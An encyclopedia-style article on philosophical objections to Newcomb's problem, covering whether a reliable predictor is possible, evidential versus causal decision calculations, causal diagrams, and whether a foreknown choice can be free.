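# Metaphysical objections to Newcomb's problem: whether the predictor is possible and whether the choice is free of the past

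## Newcomb's problem, the predictor's accuracy and causal diagrams

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when she is uncertain of the outcomes of her acts. A predictor forecasts what you will do, fills a box or leaves it empty according to the forecast, and then lets you choose. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem in the early 1960s. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 in the essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice".

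Most of the literature since then is about which choice is rational. A smaller group of philosophers objects to the question itself. Some hold that no such predictor could exist, some that a person whose choice is so predictable is not really choosing, and some that the usual account of how the choice relates to the past is mistaken. How strong these objections are depends on details that short versions of the problem leave out, especially what "accurate" means and what causes what.

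### The boxes and the payoffs

You face two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other, which is opaque, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that you would one-box, and left that box empty if it forecast that you would two-box. Nothing you do now can change the contents, and you know all of this.

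| | The predictor forecast one-boxing | The predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Nozick's version, both boxes are opaque. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, make the $1,000 box transparent, as most authors now do, and note that this doesn't change the structure of the case. To close a loophole, Nozick also stipulated that if the predictor foresees that you will toss a coin to decide, it puts nothing in the box that could hold $1 million.

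In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) spells out other conditions that writers usually leave unstated. The chooser cares only about the money, and she plays once, so she has no reputation to build for later rounds. The predictor is part of the physical world and does not look directly into the future. Nozick also set backward causation aside. The chooser has ample time to think after the boxes are filled. Neal treats this last condition as crucial because her earlier thinking might have influenced the prediction.

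### Two calculations

Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, and that people split about evenly over what it is. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2020, 39.0% favoured two-boxing and 31.2% one-boxing. Each side supports its answer with a calculation.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act that, taken as evidence, makes good outcomes most probable. A follower of EDT asks how much money she should expect on learning that she had one-boxed, and how much on learning that she had two-boxed. Let R be the predictor's accuracy, meaning the probability that the forecast was right given the choice made, and let it be the same for both choices. Then the expected payouts are:

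- One-boxing: R × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000, which comes to $1,001,000 − R × $1,000,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payout when R × $2,000,000 exceeds $1,001,000, or when R exceeds 0.5005. With R at 0.9, the figure Schmidtz and Wright use, the expected payouts are $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. With R at 0.5006, they are $500,600 and $500,400, so a follower of EDT should one-box even when the predictor is barely more accurate than a coin toss.

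Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed what the act cannot affect. Your choice cannot affect a box that is already full or empty. So let p be your probability that the million is in there, whatever that probability happens to be:

- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more for every value of p, and R does not appear in the calculation. This is the dominance argument in arithmetic form, since the lower entry in each column of the table is $1,000 more than the upper one. The philosopher David Lewis (1979) accepted this consequence in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, holding that it is rational to take the thousand however reliable the predictive process may be.

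Dominance is not always a safe principle, though. Suppose the table's columns are instead "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". If the predictor is right, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. If the predictor is wrong, one-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing pays $1,001,000. Neither choice dominates in this table. To decide between the tables, Schmidtz and Wright use Nozick's test of whether the act influences which column you are in. Because the forecast has already been made, your choice determines whether the predictor turns out right but not whether the box is full. A defender of dominance therefore has grounds for preferring the original table.

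Nozick supported the test with the case of a man choosing a career. Schmidtz and Wright call him Joe. Joe knows that his father is either Stu, who died of an inheritable disease, or Tom, who did not have it. The gene behind Stu's disease also inclines people towards academic life. Joe would rather be an academic, but becoming an athlete would be evidence that Tom is his father, and hence that he will stay healthy. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose athletics for that reason, since nothing Joe does now can change who his father was. Two-boxers think the contents of the opaque box are fixed in the same way. One-boxers have to explain how the two cases differ or accept the odd conclusion that Joe should become an athlete.

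### Accurate in what sense

A perfect predictor has R equal to 1, a near-perfect predictor has R just below 1, and a predictor of modest accuracy beats chance but errs often. Nozick required only a near-perfect predictor. In his story, you have enormous confidence in the predictor, know of no case in which it was wrong, and conclude that its prediction of your present choice is *almost* certainly correct.

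Nozick's problem allows the predictor a small chance of error, so an objection that works only against perfect predictors does not apply to it. If the predictor were perfect, the outcomes worth $0 and $1,001,000 would be impossible, and it would be hard to say what the dominance argument is comparing.

The conflict between the two theories does not require a near-perfect predictor either. Lewis's version of this point also covers a predictor that is better at spotting one-boxers than two-boxers, or the reverse. Let a be the chooser's probability that the forecast is right given that she one-boxes, and b her probability that it is right given that she two-boxes. Let r be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. In Lewis's terms, a follower of EDT one-boxes when the average of a and b exceeds (1 + r)/2. If value is proportional to money, r is 0.001 and the threshold is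 again 0.5005. The threshold depends on the stakes. If the transparent box held $500,000, the average would have to exceed 0.75.

A predictor can also be right most of the time without being accurate in the sense of R. Imagine that 95 of every 100 people one-box, and that the predictor says "one box" about everybody. It is right 95% of the time, but it is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, so a is 1, b is 0, and their average is 0.5, just short of the threshold. Even EDT then favours two-boxing, which is sensible because the million is in everybody's opaque box and two-boxers get $1,001,000. The average is also 0.5 for any other forecast unrelated to the choice. If the predictor says "one box" about a randomly chosen fraction of people, a equals that fraction and b equals the remainder.

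Isaac Levi's complaint about Newcomb's problem, in *Newcomb's many problems* (1978, first published in 1975), rests on this gap between overall accuracy and accuracy given each choice. As Neal reports the argument, Levi read "highly accurate" as a claim about overall accuracy and concluded that the problem, so described, has no determinate solution, because the EDT calculation needs the accuracy given each choice. Schmidtz and Wright put Levi's point slightly differently. The calculation needs the claim that the predictor forecast one-boxing for 90% of the people who one-box, but it is natural to hear "right 90 percent of the time" as the claim that 90% of the people forecast to one-box do so.

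Those two figures can differ widely. Suppose that, among 100 people, the predictor forecasts one-boxing for 10, of whom 9 one-box, and two-boxing for 90, of whom 81 two-box. Each kind of forecast is right 90% of the time, but the predictor correctly forecast the choice of only 9 of the 18 people who one-boxed.

Neal answers Levi by stipulating R directly as the predictor's accuracy given each choice, arguing that this measures the predictor's skill whatever the mix of participants. This seems to be the right repair, and most later authors do the same. However, a long record without mistakes is weak evidence about R if nearly everyone in it made the same choice, so Neal rules out groups of participants in which everybody ends up choosing alike.

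He also requires that R reflect the chooser's own probability. An outside observer can estimate R from past frequencies, but the chooser makes the calculation, and she knows things about herself that the observer doesn't, such as that she hated her decision theory course or is leaning towards one box. For the case to count as a Newcomb problem, none of this knowledge may rationally shift her probability that the forecast is right, given either choice, by more than a small margin.

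### Causal diagrams

The dispute over what the choice can and cannot affect is easier to follow in a causal diagram, in which variables appear as nodes and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. Take a barometer on a kitchen wall. Air pressure moves the needle, and air pressure also brings storms:

needle ← air pressure → storm

Air pressure affects both the barometer needle and the chance of a storm, so the two are correlated even though no arrow joins them. Suppose the pressure drops on 20 days out of 100, the needle falls on exactly those days, and a storm follows on 15 of them. Another 4 storms arrive on the remaining 80 days. Somebody who *observes* a low needle should put the chance of a storm at 15 in 20, or 75%. If she instead *sets* the needle low with a finger, she learns nothing about the air, so the chance stays at 19%, the rate over all 100 days. Setting a variable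 from outside is called an intervention. It removes the arrow from air pressure to the needle and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged.

Air pressure is an exogenous node here, meaning that no arrows point to it. It has causes, but the diagram leaves them out. Drawing it this way means assuming that air pressure is independent of every node that is not its effect. This assumption can fail. Suppose a child sometimes flicks the needle, and her flicking gets its own node with an arrow to the needle. That node is exogenous if she flicks the needle on a whim. But if she flicks it because changes in pressure make her ears ache, the diagram needs an arrow from air pressure to her flicking.

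Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, expresses causal diagrams as equations, one for each variable. Each equation determines the variable's value from its direct causes and a remainder that stands for everything the model does not explain. The remainders must be independent of one another, so if two variables share a cause that is missing from the model, the modeller has to add it as a node. To represent an intervention on a variable, the modeller replaces its equation with a constant.

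In this notation, EDT and CDT differ only in how they calculate the expected utility of an act. A is the act and U is the chooser's utility. EDT selects the act a with the highest E(U | A = a), the expected utility after observing that the act is a. CDT selects the act with the highest E(U(a)), the expected utility if something set the act to a. Sjölander takes both expectations from the agent's own model of the world, which may be wrong.

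Here is the usual diagram of Newcomb's problem, on two lines:

earlier state of the chooser → forecast → contents of the opaque box → payout

earlier state of the chooser → choice → payout

The earlier state (her brain, character and habits of reasoning when the predictor examined her) is a common cause of the forecast and the choice. Nozick observed in an endnote to his essay that some such initial state partly explains both. No arrow runs from the choice to the forecast. On this diagram, the choice is correlated with the million but doesn't cause it, just as a barometer's needle is correlated with a storm but doesn't cause it. A follower of EDT treats her choice as something she observes, while a follower of CDT treats it as something she sets.

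Lewis argued that the missing arrow from the choice to the forecast matters more than the order of events. The problem would be the same if the forecast came at the same time as the choice or after it, so long as the choice had no effect on the forecast. No one even has to make a forecast, provided that some process with predictive power, such as a replica of the chooser facing replicas of the boxes, controls whether she gets the million.

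Schmidtz and Wright would two-box if they knew that the choice had no effect on the contents, as the missing arrow implies, but they would one-box if they could not rule out an effect. Let q be the chooser's probability that her choice controls the box completely, so that one-boxing fills it and two-boxing empties it. With Nozick's payoffs, one-boxing has an expected gain of q × $1,000,000 from this control and costs $1,000, so even a follower of CDT should one-box if q exceeds one in a thousand.

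### What the objections deny

One objection is that the predictor cannot exist. In terms of the diagram, this means that no forecast could match the choice as closely as the story requires. Neal quotes two philosophers who make different versions of this objection. J. L. Mackie wrote in 1977 that no conceivable situation fits the whole of the natural specification. Arif Ahmed wrote in 2014 that no real person has faced or ever will face a predictor that is right 90% of the time. Ahmed's claim is much weaker, since a case that never arises may still be a fair test of a theory. Neal rejects both claims for predictors of modest accuracy, and the accuracy threshold of 0.5005 is certainly low. Lewis's answer to people who would rather not trust their intuitions about such "goofball cases" was that prisoners' dilemmas have the same structure and are common.

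Another objection accepts that the predictor is possible but denies that the person in front of the boxes chooses. If her earlier state settles what she will do, the objector says, asking what she *should* do is pointless. Mackie also made this objection. According to Neal, he called the question "idle" where previous character determines the choice, but was less dismissive where character leaves the choice partly open and the predictor is correspondingly imperfect. Unlike an objection about feasibility, this one concerns the causal arrow from the earlier state to the choice, so building the predictor would not answer it.

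Another objection grants both the predictor and the choice but holds that the causal diagram misrepresents the choice. Someone who is deliberating feels that she is starting something new, which suggests that her choice should be an exogenous node, with no arrow from her past. The predictor's success suggests that there is such an arrow. One response keeps the arrow but treats choosing as an intervention on oneself, so that the agent can still reason as if the choice were free. Another places the decision before the forecast and makes the forecast one of its effects, in which case CDT favours one-boxing too.

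## Whether a free choice can be foreknown

If a predictor already knows what you will do, you may seem to have nothing left to choose. Readers raised this objection soon after the problem reached a wide audience. Martin Gardner's 1974 *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* printed Nozick's comments on letters from *Scientific American* readers. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the problem, 89 would take one box, 37 would take both and five proposed to cheat. Another 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four argued that no such predictor can exist because assuming one leads to a contradiction.

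Theological fatalism is a much older version of the same worry. It holds that if God knows what people will do, they are not free to do anything else. William Lane Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, uses Newcomb's problem to argue that theological fatalism is mistaken. His distinctions are useful whether or not the predictor is God.

### The incompatibility argument

Against a perfect predictor, the objection runs as follows:

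1. An agent chooses freely only if she could do otherwise.
2. By the time she chooses, the predictor has made a forecast, and nothing she does can change it.
3. A perfect predictor's forecast cannot be false.
4. If she did something other than what the predictor forecast, the forecast would be false.
5. Therefore she cannot do otherwise, and she does not choose freely.

Craig quotes a closely related argument from the philosopher Don Locke. Locke held in 1978 that if the predictor is absolutely infallible, the chooser can no more depart from the forecast than the predictor can go back and change it.

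Premise 4 only defines a false forecast. Premise 3 is harder to assess because "cannot" is ambiguous. A bachelor cannot be married, in the sense that nobody can be both at once, but it doesn't follow that John, who is a bachelor, is unable to marry. Let F be "the predictor forecast one-boxing" and A be "she one-boxes". Perfect prediction gives the objector "necessarily, if F then A". Adding F yields A, which means that she *will not* do otherwise. It does not yield "necessarily A", which the objector needs to show that she *cannot* do otherwise.

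To close this gap, the objector has to put premise 2 to work. Write N(p) for "p is true, and she has no power over whether it is". The argument then becomes:

- N(F): the predictor forecast one-boxing, and she has no power over that.
- N(if F then A): the choice matches the forecast, and she has no power over that.
- Therefore N(A): she one-boxes, and she has no power over that.

This is a much better argument. Its second line depends on the kind of perfection the predictor has. Craig distinguishes a merely inerrant predictor, which never in fact makes a mistake, from an infallible one, which cannot make a mistake. If the predictor is merely inerrant, the chooser may well be able to prove it wrong, even though she never does. The second line is then false, and the argument fails.

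With an infallible predictor, the second line is true, so the dispute is about the first. Nothing she does now will *cause* a different forecast to have been made, but Craig holds that if she were to take both boxes, the predictor *would have* forecast that, since an infallible predictor is right in every possible situation. In this sense the forecast depends on her choice. An objector will answer that she can do only what is possible given the past exactly as it was, including the forecast. Anyone who accepts this principle will conclude that an infallible forecast removes her freedom, as would any other earlier fact that guaranteed the choice. If we reject the principle, we can say that she is able to take both boxes, although she won't, and although the past would have been different if she had.

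*Against Newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025) presents two arguments by the philosopher Terence Horgan about what a chooser has the power to achieve when the predictor is perfect. The two-boxing argument is a version of dominance reasoning, on which she has the power to get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whether or not the million is there. On the one-boxing argument, she knows that the forecast will match her choice, so she has no power to falsify it, but she can either take both boxes and get $1,000 or take one and get $1,000,000. The arguments differ on which outcomes are within her power, but both assume that she can take either one box or two. So being unable to falsify a forecast is not obviously the same as being unable to choose.

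None of this applies to the near-perfect predictor in Nozick's own version, because premise 3 is false of it. Rejecting Nozick's problem, and not just the version with a perfect predictor, requires another argument.

### The friend who can see into the box

George Schlesinger offered one in a 1974 article. He started from a character in Nozick's essay, a friend of the chooser who sits on the far side of the opaque box, where its wall is transparent. The friend can see whether the million is there. Whatever he sees, he hopes that she will take both boxes, since she will then leave with $1,000 more. Nozick used the friend to make two-boxing more attractive. Schlesinger, as Craig reports him, used the friend to show that the story contradicts itself:

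1. A well-wisher always advises the chooser to do what is in her best interests.
2. A well-wisher who can see the contents will advise taking both boxes, whatever he sees.
3. So taking both boxes is in her best interests.
4. If the predictor is virtually infallible, taking one box is in her best interests.
5. These cannot both be true, so there is no such predictor.

A contradiction shows only that some part of the story must be false. In *The Unpredictability of Some Human Choices*, Schlesinger (1977) rejects the inductive claim that the predictor's past successes show it to be virtually infallible, since it is surely possible to put two boxes in front of somebody. As Creature and Creator's *Newcomb's Problem* summarizes his 1974 article, Schlesinger advises taking both boxes because voluntary choices are inherently unpredictable.

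But a two-boxer such as Lewis, who would take both boxes however reliable the predictor, can accept Schlesinger's third step and reject his fourth. On that view the friend gives good advice, the predictor is still reliable, and there is no contradiction. Schlesinger's argument counts against the possibility of such a predictor only if the reasons for one-boxing and for two-boxing are both sound, which hardly anyone believes.

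One-boxers have to resist the second step instead, and Craig does so by questioning what "if she took both" means. Lewis's standard reading keeps the past as it was and changes only the choice and what follows from it. But people sometimes reason backwards. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man obsessive about getting eight hours of sleep, who says that if he had got up at 6am, he would have gone to bed at 10pm. Horgan thought that Newcomb's problem calls for this backtracking reading, which preserves the predictor's accuracy but changes the past. If the friend reads the conditional in Horgan's way, he will see the million and think "if she were going to take both, this would not be here". Craig adds that hoping is then out of place, because the friend knows from looking in the box what she is about to do and can only rejoice or be sorry.

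This reply works better for an infallible predictor than for a near-perfect one. If the predictor is wrong once in a thousand times, a friend who sees the million can't be certain that the chooser will one-box, and he has every reason to hope that she is the exception and takes both boxes. Craig also has to say something strange about a chooser who can see the money herself. He writes that if she were to take both boxes, the million would turn out to have been hallucinatory or in some way unreal.

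A one-boxer might say instead that the friend knows more than the chooser, and that good advice depends on what the adviser knows. This is true, but in ordinary cases the chooser would have to hear the advice to benefit from it. Here she can work it out in advance, because the advice is the same whatever the friend sees. Even a follower of EDT would take both boxes after looking inside, whether or not she found the million. One-boxers therefore have to accept that it can be rational to act against advice that a better-informed friend would certainly give. That is uncomfortable but not contradictory, and it gives no reason to doubt that the predictor is possible.

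### Mackie's survey of predictors

In "Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation" (1977), J. L. Mackie went through the ways a predictor might achieve its record and asked whether each one fits the whole story. The story seems to require that the choice not affect the contents of the box, that the choice still be open when the chooser makes it, and that the predictor's record be a good guide to her own case.

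| How the predictor succeeds | What goes wrong | What the chooser should do |
|---|---|---|
| It always puts in the million, and a hidden trapdoor removes the money if she takes both boxes | The choice affects the contents | Take one box |
| The choice causes the earlier forecast | The choice affects the contents | Take one box |
| She plays many rounds, and the predictor learns from her earlier choices | The choice affects the contents in later rounds | Take one box |
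| It hypnotises her into making the choice that it forecast | The choice is not open | Nothing: advice is useless to her |
| It has an infallible psychology, and her character settles what she will do | The choice is not open | Nothing: advice is useless to her |
| It has been extremely lucky | The record is no guide to her case | Take both boxes |
| It uses hypnosis or psychology that a few people can defeat | If she is one of those people, the record is no guide to her case | Take both boxes |

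Mackie also considered a player who can shape her own character before the predictor examines her. She would do well to become a one-boxer, but then the choice that earns the million comes before the forecast. She would do even better, if she could, to develop a character that fools the predictor by looking like a one-boxer's until the last minute, and then take both boxes.

Mackie concluded that the paradoxical situation, as intended, "simply cannot occur". He meant that no situation gives both calculations their full force at once, because specifying the mechanism always favours one choice or makes the question pointless. He did not claim that accurate predictors are impossible, and he described several. His position therefore differs from that of the reader who wrote to *Scientific American* to say that the predictor can't exist.

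The survey seems least convincing for a near-perfect predictor that relies on ordinary psychology. Suppose the chooser's earlier state makes one choice very likely without determining it. The closest case in the table is the last row, where Mackie advises taking both boxes. A two-boxer would call this the correct solution to Newcomb's problem, not evidence that the problem can't arise. A one-boxer would reply that the chooser has no reason to think she is one of the few people the predictor gets wrong.

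A survey of cases can also fail by leaving one out. Neal reports that the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez was not convinced in 2018 that Mackie had covered every conceivable possibility. But Bermúdez doubted that anyone sceptical of the problem's value would want to invent more and more elaborate explanations for a mysterious being's powers. He instead challenged the problem's defenders to describe a case in full and explain convincingly how a rational chooser in it could have the probabilities that the problem requires. This seems fairer than asking sceptics to refute every mechanism, since the mechanism matters only because of what it allows the chooser to believe and to affect.

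### Choices that reach into the past

Mackie called backward causation an extravagant assumption, but it would make the million an effect of one-boxing, so CDT would agree with EDT. Leslie (1991) observes that there would be no paradox if the chooser knew that her act caused the predictor to have forecast it. Nozick similarly conceded that you should simply take one box if the predictor sees the future and is no more likely to be wrong than someone standing beside you and watching.

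In Gardner's column, Nozick passed on a difficulty that Newcomb saw for believers in backward causation. Suppose the predictor writes a whole number on a slip of paper in the opaque box, and the chooser wins the million only if the number is prime. Her choice can't affect whether a given number is prime, since that is a matter of arithmetic. Nozick answered that it doesn't need to, because a believer in backward causation can say that it affects which number the predictor wrote down.

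Craig argues that the contents of the opaque box depend on the later choice without being caused by it, using an argument from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. If the chooser were to take both boxes, God would have believed that she would. If she were to take both and God had believed it, God would have left the opaque box empty. So if she were to take both, the opaque box would be empty. By the same reasoning, if she were to take only the opaque box, it would contain the million.

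Craig denies that this makes the present cause the past, because the relation between a true statement and the fact that makes it true is not causal. If you eat toast tomorrow, today's statement "you will eat toast tomorrow" is true because of what you do, but eating the toast has no effect on the past. God knows all true statements, including those about future choices. The chooser therefore makes true the statement that God knew, and she could have made a different one true. On this account, God's knowledge implies only that she will not choose otherwise. Craig quotes the philosopher James Cargile's remark that the player is free but "cannot escape being 'seen' making his free choice".

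This is a good answer to the charge that foreknowledge compels a person's choice. It does assume that statements about future free choices are already true, which philosophers who regard the future as open deny. It also may not support Craig's claim that even committed two-boxers must take one box when God is the predictor. A strict follower of CDT holds fixed whatever her act does not *cause*, and Craig insists that the choice doesn't cause God's belief, so she could accept his whole account of foreknowledge and still take both boxes. If Craig says that the belief's dependence on the choice is enough like causation to change her decision, he is close to the backward causation he wanted to avoid. One-boxing is uncontroversial if the choice causes the forecast, but less so if the choice only makes the forecast true.

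#### Schmidt's dwarfs

In *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, Jan Hendrik Schmidt (1998) tries to show that the game could be played in a universe with ordinary deterministic physics. His predictors are dwarfs many orders of magnitude smaller than the particles that make up human bodies, so they can measure those particles precisely enough to predict a person's behaviour for the next 24 hours.

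On her birthday, the player finds two boxes. One holds a cheque for £1,000. The other looks empty but, according to a note, holds a cheque too tiny for any human instrument to detect. She has one minute to decide, and the dwarfs wrote the tiny cheque 24 hours before that minute ends. They made it out for £1,000,000 if they predicted that she would leave the £1,000, and for nothing if they predicted that she would take it. Thousands of other people have already played. Everyone who left the £1,000 became a millionaire, and everyone who took it found the other cheque worthless.

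Nothing in this physics sends matter or energy into the past. The arrangement of particles before the prediction causes both the forecast and the choice, so the causal diagram is the usual one with a common cause. Schmidt accepts this as a legitimate description, suitable for a dwarf engineer. But he thinks that people living with the game would come to prefer another, on which the player's decision brings about the earlier writing of the cheque. He gives two main reasons:

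- **Means and ends.** The player leaves the £1,000 *in order that* the dwarfs will have written the larger cheque. Ordinarily, if someone does one thing as a means to another, the first is among the causes of the second.
- **Responsibility.** Suppose tiny robots kill a dwarf whenever they predict that the player will take the £1,000. A player who knows this and takes the money anyway seems guilty of the death, although it happened the day before.

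Schmidt also argues that this kind of influence can't produce time-travel paradoxes, such as someone preventing her own birth. A human act can affect the dwarfs' world at most 24 hours earlier, through their predictions. The dwarfs can push human-sized matter only very slightly, so anything they do takes at least 24 hours and one minute to have a noticeable effect. Any noticeable effect that a human act has on the human world through the dwarfs therefore comes at least a minute after the act.

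He uses the same delay to answer Schlesinger. If the player asks the dwarfs for advice before they make their prediction, they tell her to leave the £1,000. If she asks later, they know what they wrote, but no advice can reach her in time. As far as the dwarfs know, there is no all-seeing friend who whispers "take both". This may not persuade a two-boxer, since the friend's point depends on what is in the box, not on whether anyone is there to report it.

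Neal says that Schmidt's story contains no backward causation in the ordinary sense, and this seems right. The test of means and ends is too permissive. Joe, the man choosing between athletics and academic life, might also choose athletics "in order that" Tom should have been his father, and nobody would conclude that Joe chose his own parent. Unlike Joe's correlation, the dwarfs' has no exceptions, but such a correlation can still come from a common cause. Schmidt acknowledges that his thesis is about which description people would find natural. This does not settle what the player should do, because a two-boxer will find the other description more natural.

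Neal also objects to the one-minute limit. If the argument depended on so little time for thought, he says, Schmidt's paper would refute itself, since it took more than a minute to write. The argument doesn't seem to need the limit. If the player had an hour, the dwarfs could still predict her choice 24 hours ahead, and any leak would still arrive a minute after she had chosen.

Schmidt's story is a fairly good reply to people who call the game physically impossible. He had not finished proving that such dwarfs could exist, even under Newtonian physics, and physicists usually interpret quantum theory as indeterministic. But he points to the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation, which is deterministic, as a sign that determinism has not been refuted. The story is a weaker reply to Mackie. The dwarfs are a version of his infallible psychologist, except that they predict from particles instead of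 character, and Mackie would say that the player's choice is not open. Whether he would be right depends on whether a choice that physics has settled can still be free.

### The compatibilist reply

Compatibilists hold that a free choice can be foreknown, because they think a choice is free if it comes from the agent's own reasons and deliberation in the right way, whether or not earlier events determined it. The prosecutor in Schmidt's imaginary trial similarly argues that the player isn't excused by the fact that physics had always settled the outcome. If somebody had grabbed the player's hand and forced it onto the cheque, the court should acquit him, but he thought about both options, understood what was at stake and took the money because he wanted it.

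A compatibilist can keep premise 1 of the incompatibility argument by taking "could do otherwise" to mean "would have done otherwise if she had decided to". The chooser passes this test even with a perfect predictor, because nothing would have stopped her from taking the second box if she had decided to. Some compatibilists drop premise 1, saying that freedom depends on how she reached her choice, not on whether another was available. In *Good and Real*, Drescher (2006) takes a broadly compatibilist view, holding that genuine choice is compatible with a mechanical and even deterministic universe. Neal likewise stipulates that participants are free to reconsider only in the ordinary sense of "free", which need not involve indeterminism.

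In his comments in Gardner's column, Nozick says that prediction and determinism are separate matters. If backward causation is possible, even an uncaused decision might be predicted, because it could cause the earlier forecast. Events might also follow deterministic laws whose consequences no procedure can compute, so that not even an ideal predictor could work them out. So even if determinism destroys freedom, it does not follow that prediction does.

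His other point is that causes can work through reasons. You believe that there is a magazine in front of you partly because there is one, which makes your belief knowledge rather than a delusion. In the same way, he suggested, it may be less disturbing that facts cause our actions if one of those facts is that the action is the better one. For example, spectators can reliably predict that a strong chess player will take an undefended queen when the capture wins, because she reasons well enough to examine the board and see that it does.

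This is also the best answer to a dilemma in *Against Newcomb*. thiagovscoelho argues that the chooser can trust the forecast only if some law or mechanism links it to her act. If that mechanism bypasses her deliberation, she has no decision to make. If it leaves her deliberation effective, what she does is still open, and she can't know in advance that the forecast will match. The second half of the dilemma doesn't follow, because the chess player's deliberation is effective and the spectators can still forecast its result from knowing how she thinks. A person's thinking can determine what she does even if something else determines how she thinks. This leaves open how the choice looks to a chooser who knows she is predictable.

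Nozick admitted that his suggestion fits people who act correctly better than people who don't. If good reasons cause you to do the right thing, it is easy to call you free. It is harder to say what makes a wrong action free, since its being right can't have caused it. This is a difficulty for Newcomb's problem because philosophers disagree about which choice is right. If either side is correct, something other than good reasons moves everyone who chooses the other way. A compatibilist therefore needs an account of freedom that covers mistakes. Such accounts exist, but the chess example doesn't provide one.

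### Prediction that is merely better than chance

Some critics make the much stronger claim that if anything can predict your action with better than random accuracy, however hard you try to prevent it, then you don't have free will over that action. In one example, someone bets you $100,000 that they can predict, a day ahead, which side of the bed you will get out of, and be right more than 75% of the time over a month. If you try to be unpredictable and still lose, the critics say, you weren't choosing freely. They conclude that Newcomb's problem poses no puzzle, because someone with free will can behave like a one-boxer until the last minute and then take both boxes, while someone without it has no decision to make.

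If true, this would rule out predictors of modest accuracy along with near-perfect ones, and the conflict between EDT and CDT would disappear. But the claim is implausible for modest accuracy. Suppose there are 200 people, 100 from each of two professions. In one profession 60 people one-box and 40 two-box, and in the other the numbers are reversed. A predictor that looks only at profession, and keeps its method secret, will be right about 60 of the 100 one-boxers and 60 of the 100 two-boxers. Its R is 0.6, above the threshold of 0.5005. With the usual payoffs, the expected payoff under EDT is $600,000 for one-boxing and $401,000 for two-boxing. Yet nobody is compelled to choose either way, and 40 people in each profession do the opposite of what the predictor forecast.

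A critic can point out that these people weren't trying to be unpredictable, but neither is the chooser in Newcomb's problem. She wants money, and Nozick's rule about coin tosses gives her a reason *not* to randomise. The bet tests whether a person can defeat a forecast when she does her best to, which raises separate questions about agents who defy prediction. It also measures the wrong thing, because losing shows only that she can't produce a random sequence of mornings. She may still get up on the left side of the bed each day for her own reasons, such as where she left her slippers.

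The distinction between "will not" and "cannot" is again a problem for the advice to switch at the last minute. Perhaps anybody *can* act like a one-boxer all her life and then take both boxes. A predictor with R at 0.9 only has to be right about most of the people who plan to do this, even if every one of them can do it.

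## Choosers who defy prediction, and limits from computation and physics

Suppose that both boxes are transparent, so the chooser can see whether the million is there before she decides. The predictor follows the same rule as before, but her choice can now depend on what she sees, so a complete plan has to cover both a full box and an empty one. There are four possible plans, or policies:

| Policy | If the box is full | If the box is empty | Forecasts that would come true |
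|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one | She takes one and gets $1,000,000 | She takes one and gets $0 | One-boxing only |
| Always take both | She takes both and gets $1,001,000 | She takes both and gets $1,000 | Two-boxing only |
| Take one if full, both if empty | She takes one and gets $1,000,000 | She takes both and gets $1,000 | Either |
| Take both if full, one if empty | She takes both and gets $1,001,000 | She takes one and gets $0 | Neither |

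If she plans to take one box when it is full and both when it is empty, the predictor will be right whether or not it fills the box. Its rule therefore doesn't settle which it should do, and it could leave the box empty every time and keep a perfect record. If she plans to take both when the box is full and one when it is empty, the predictor will be wrong either way. She is then a defiant chooser, and no perfect predictor can follow its rule with her.

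The predictor may still know exactly what she would do in each case, but neither filling the box nor leaving it empty satisfies the rule. A different rule avoids this problem by having the predictor fill the box only if she would take just that box on finding it full. The defiant chooser then finds the box empty, takes only that box and leaves with nothing. The predictor's forecast of what she would do with a full box was still correct.

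Hiding the contents also removes the contradiction. If she can't tell a full box from an empty one, she can't respond to them differently. Only the policies in the top two rows remain, and each makes exactly one forecast true. Let f be the forecast and c(f) the choice she makes when the forecast is f, so the forecast is correct if c(f) = f. With transparent boxes, c can be any of the four functions in the table, including the one that swaps the two values, for which this equation has no solution. An opaque box makes c constant, so there is always a solution.

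The contradiction could return if she learned the contents another way, for instance from the friend on the far side of the box. But she would also need an unusual motive, since proving the predictor wrong when the box is empty means giving up $1,000. Someone who cares only about money, as Newcomb's problem requires, would take both boxes whatever she learned, so a prediction of two-boxing would be correct.

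### Working out a hidden forecast

An opaque box doesn't hide the forecast from someone who can calculate it. The philosopher Michael Scriven built an argument on this possibility. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, calls a person "contrapredictive" if proving a prediction wrong matters more to her than anything else at stake in the choice. He also assumes that she knows what information the predictor has about her, and that she can calculate what follows from it before she has to choose. He then argues by contradiction:

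1. Suppose the predictor's information implies that she will do A, and that she will in fact do A.
2. She has the same information, so she can work out that the predictor forecasts A.
3. She wants to falsify the forecast and is able to, so she does something else.
4. This contradicts the supposition, so the information implies either a false forecast or none.

Since true information can't imply a false forecast, Scriven concludes that even complete knowledge of such a person would not yield a forecast of her choice. He considers this more serious than the familiar problem of predictions that fail because someone announces them, such as a poll that changes the election: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." A pollster can avoid the familiar problem by not publishing the poll.

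Scriven argues that the chooser can also defy an onlooker who knows about both her and the predictor, if she knows what the onlooker knows. But he concedes that she can defeat only one fewer predictor than she has options. In Newcomb's problem she has two options, so she can be sure of defeating only one predictor, because if two predictors disagree, one of them will be right.

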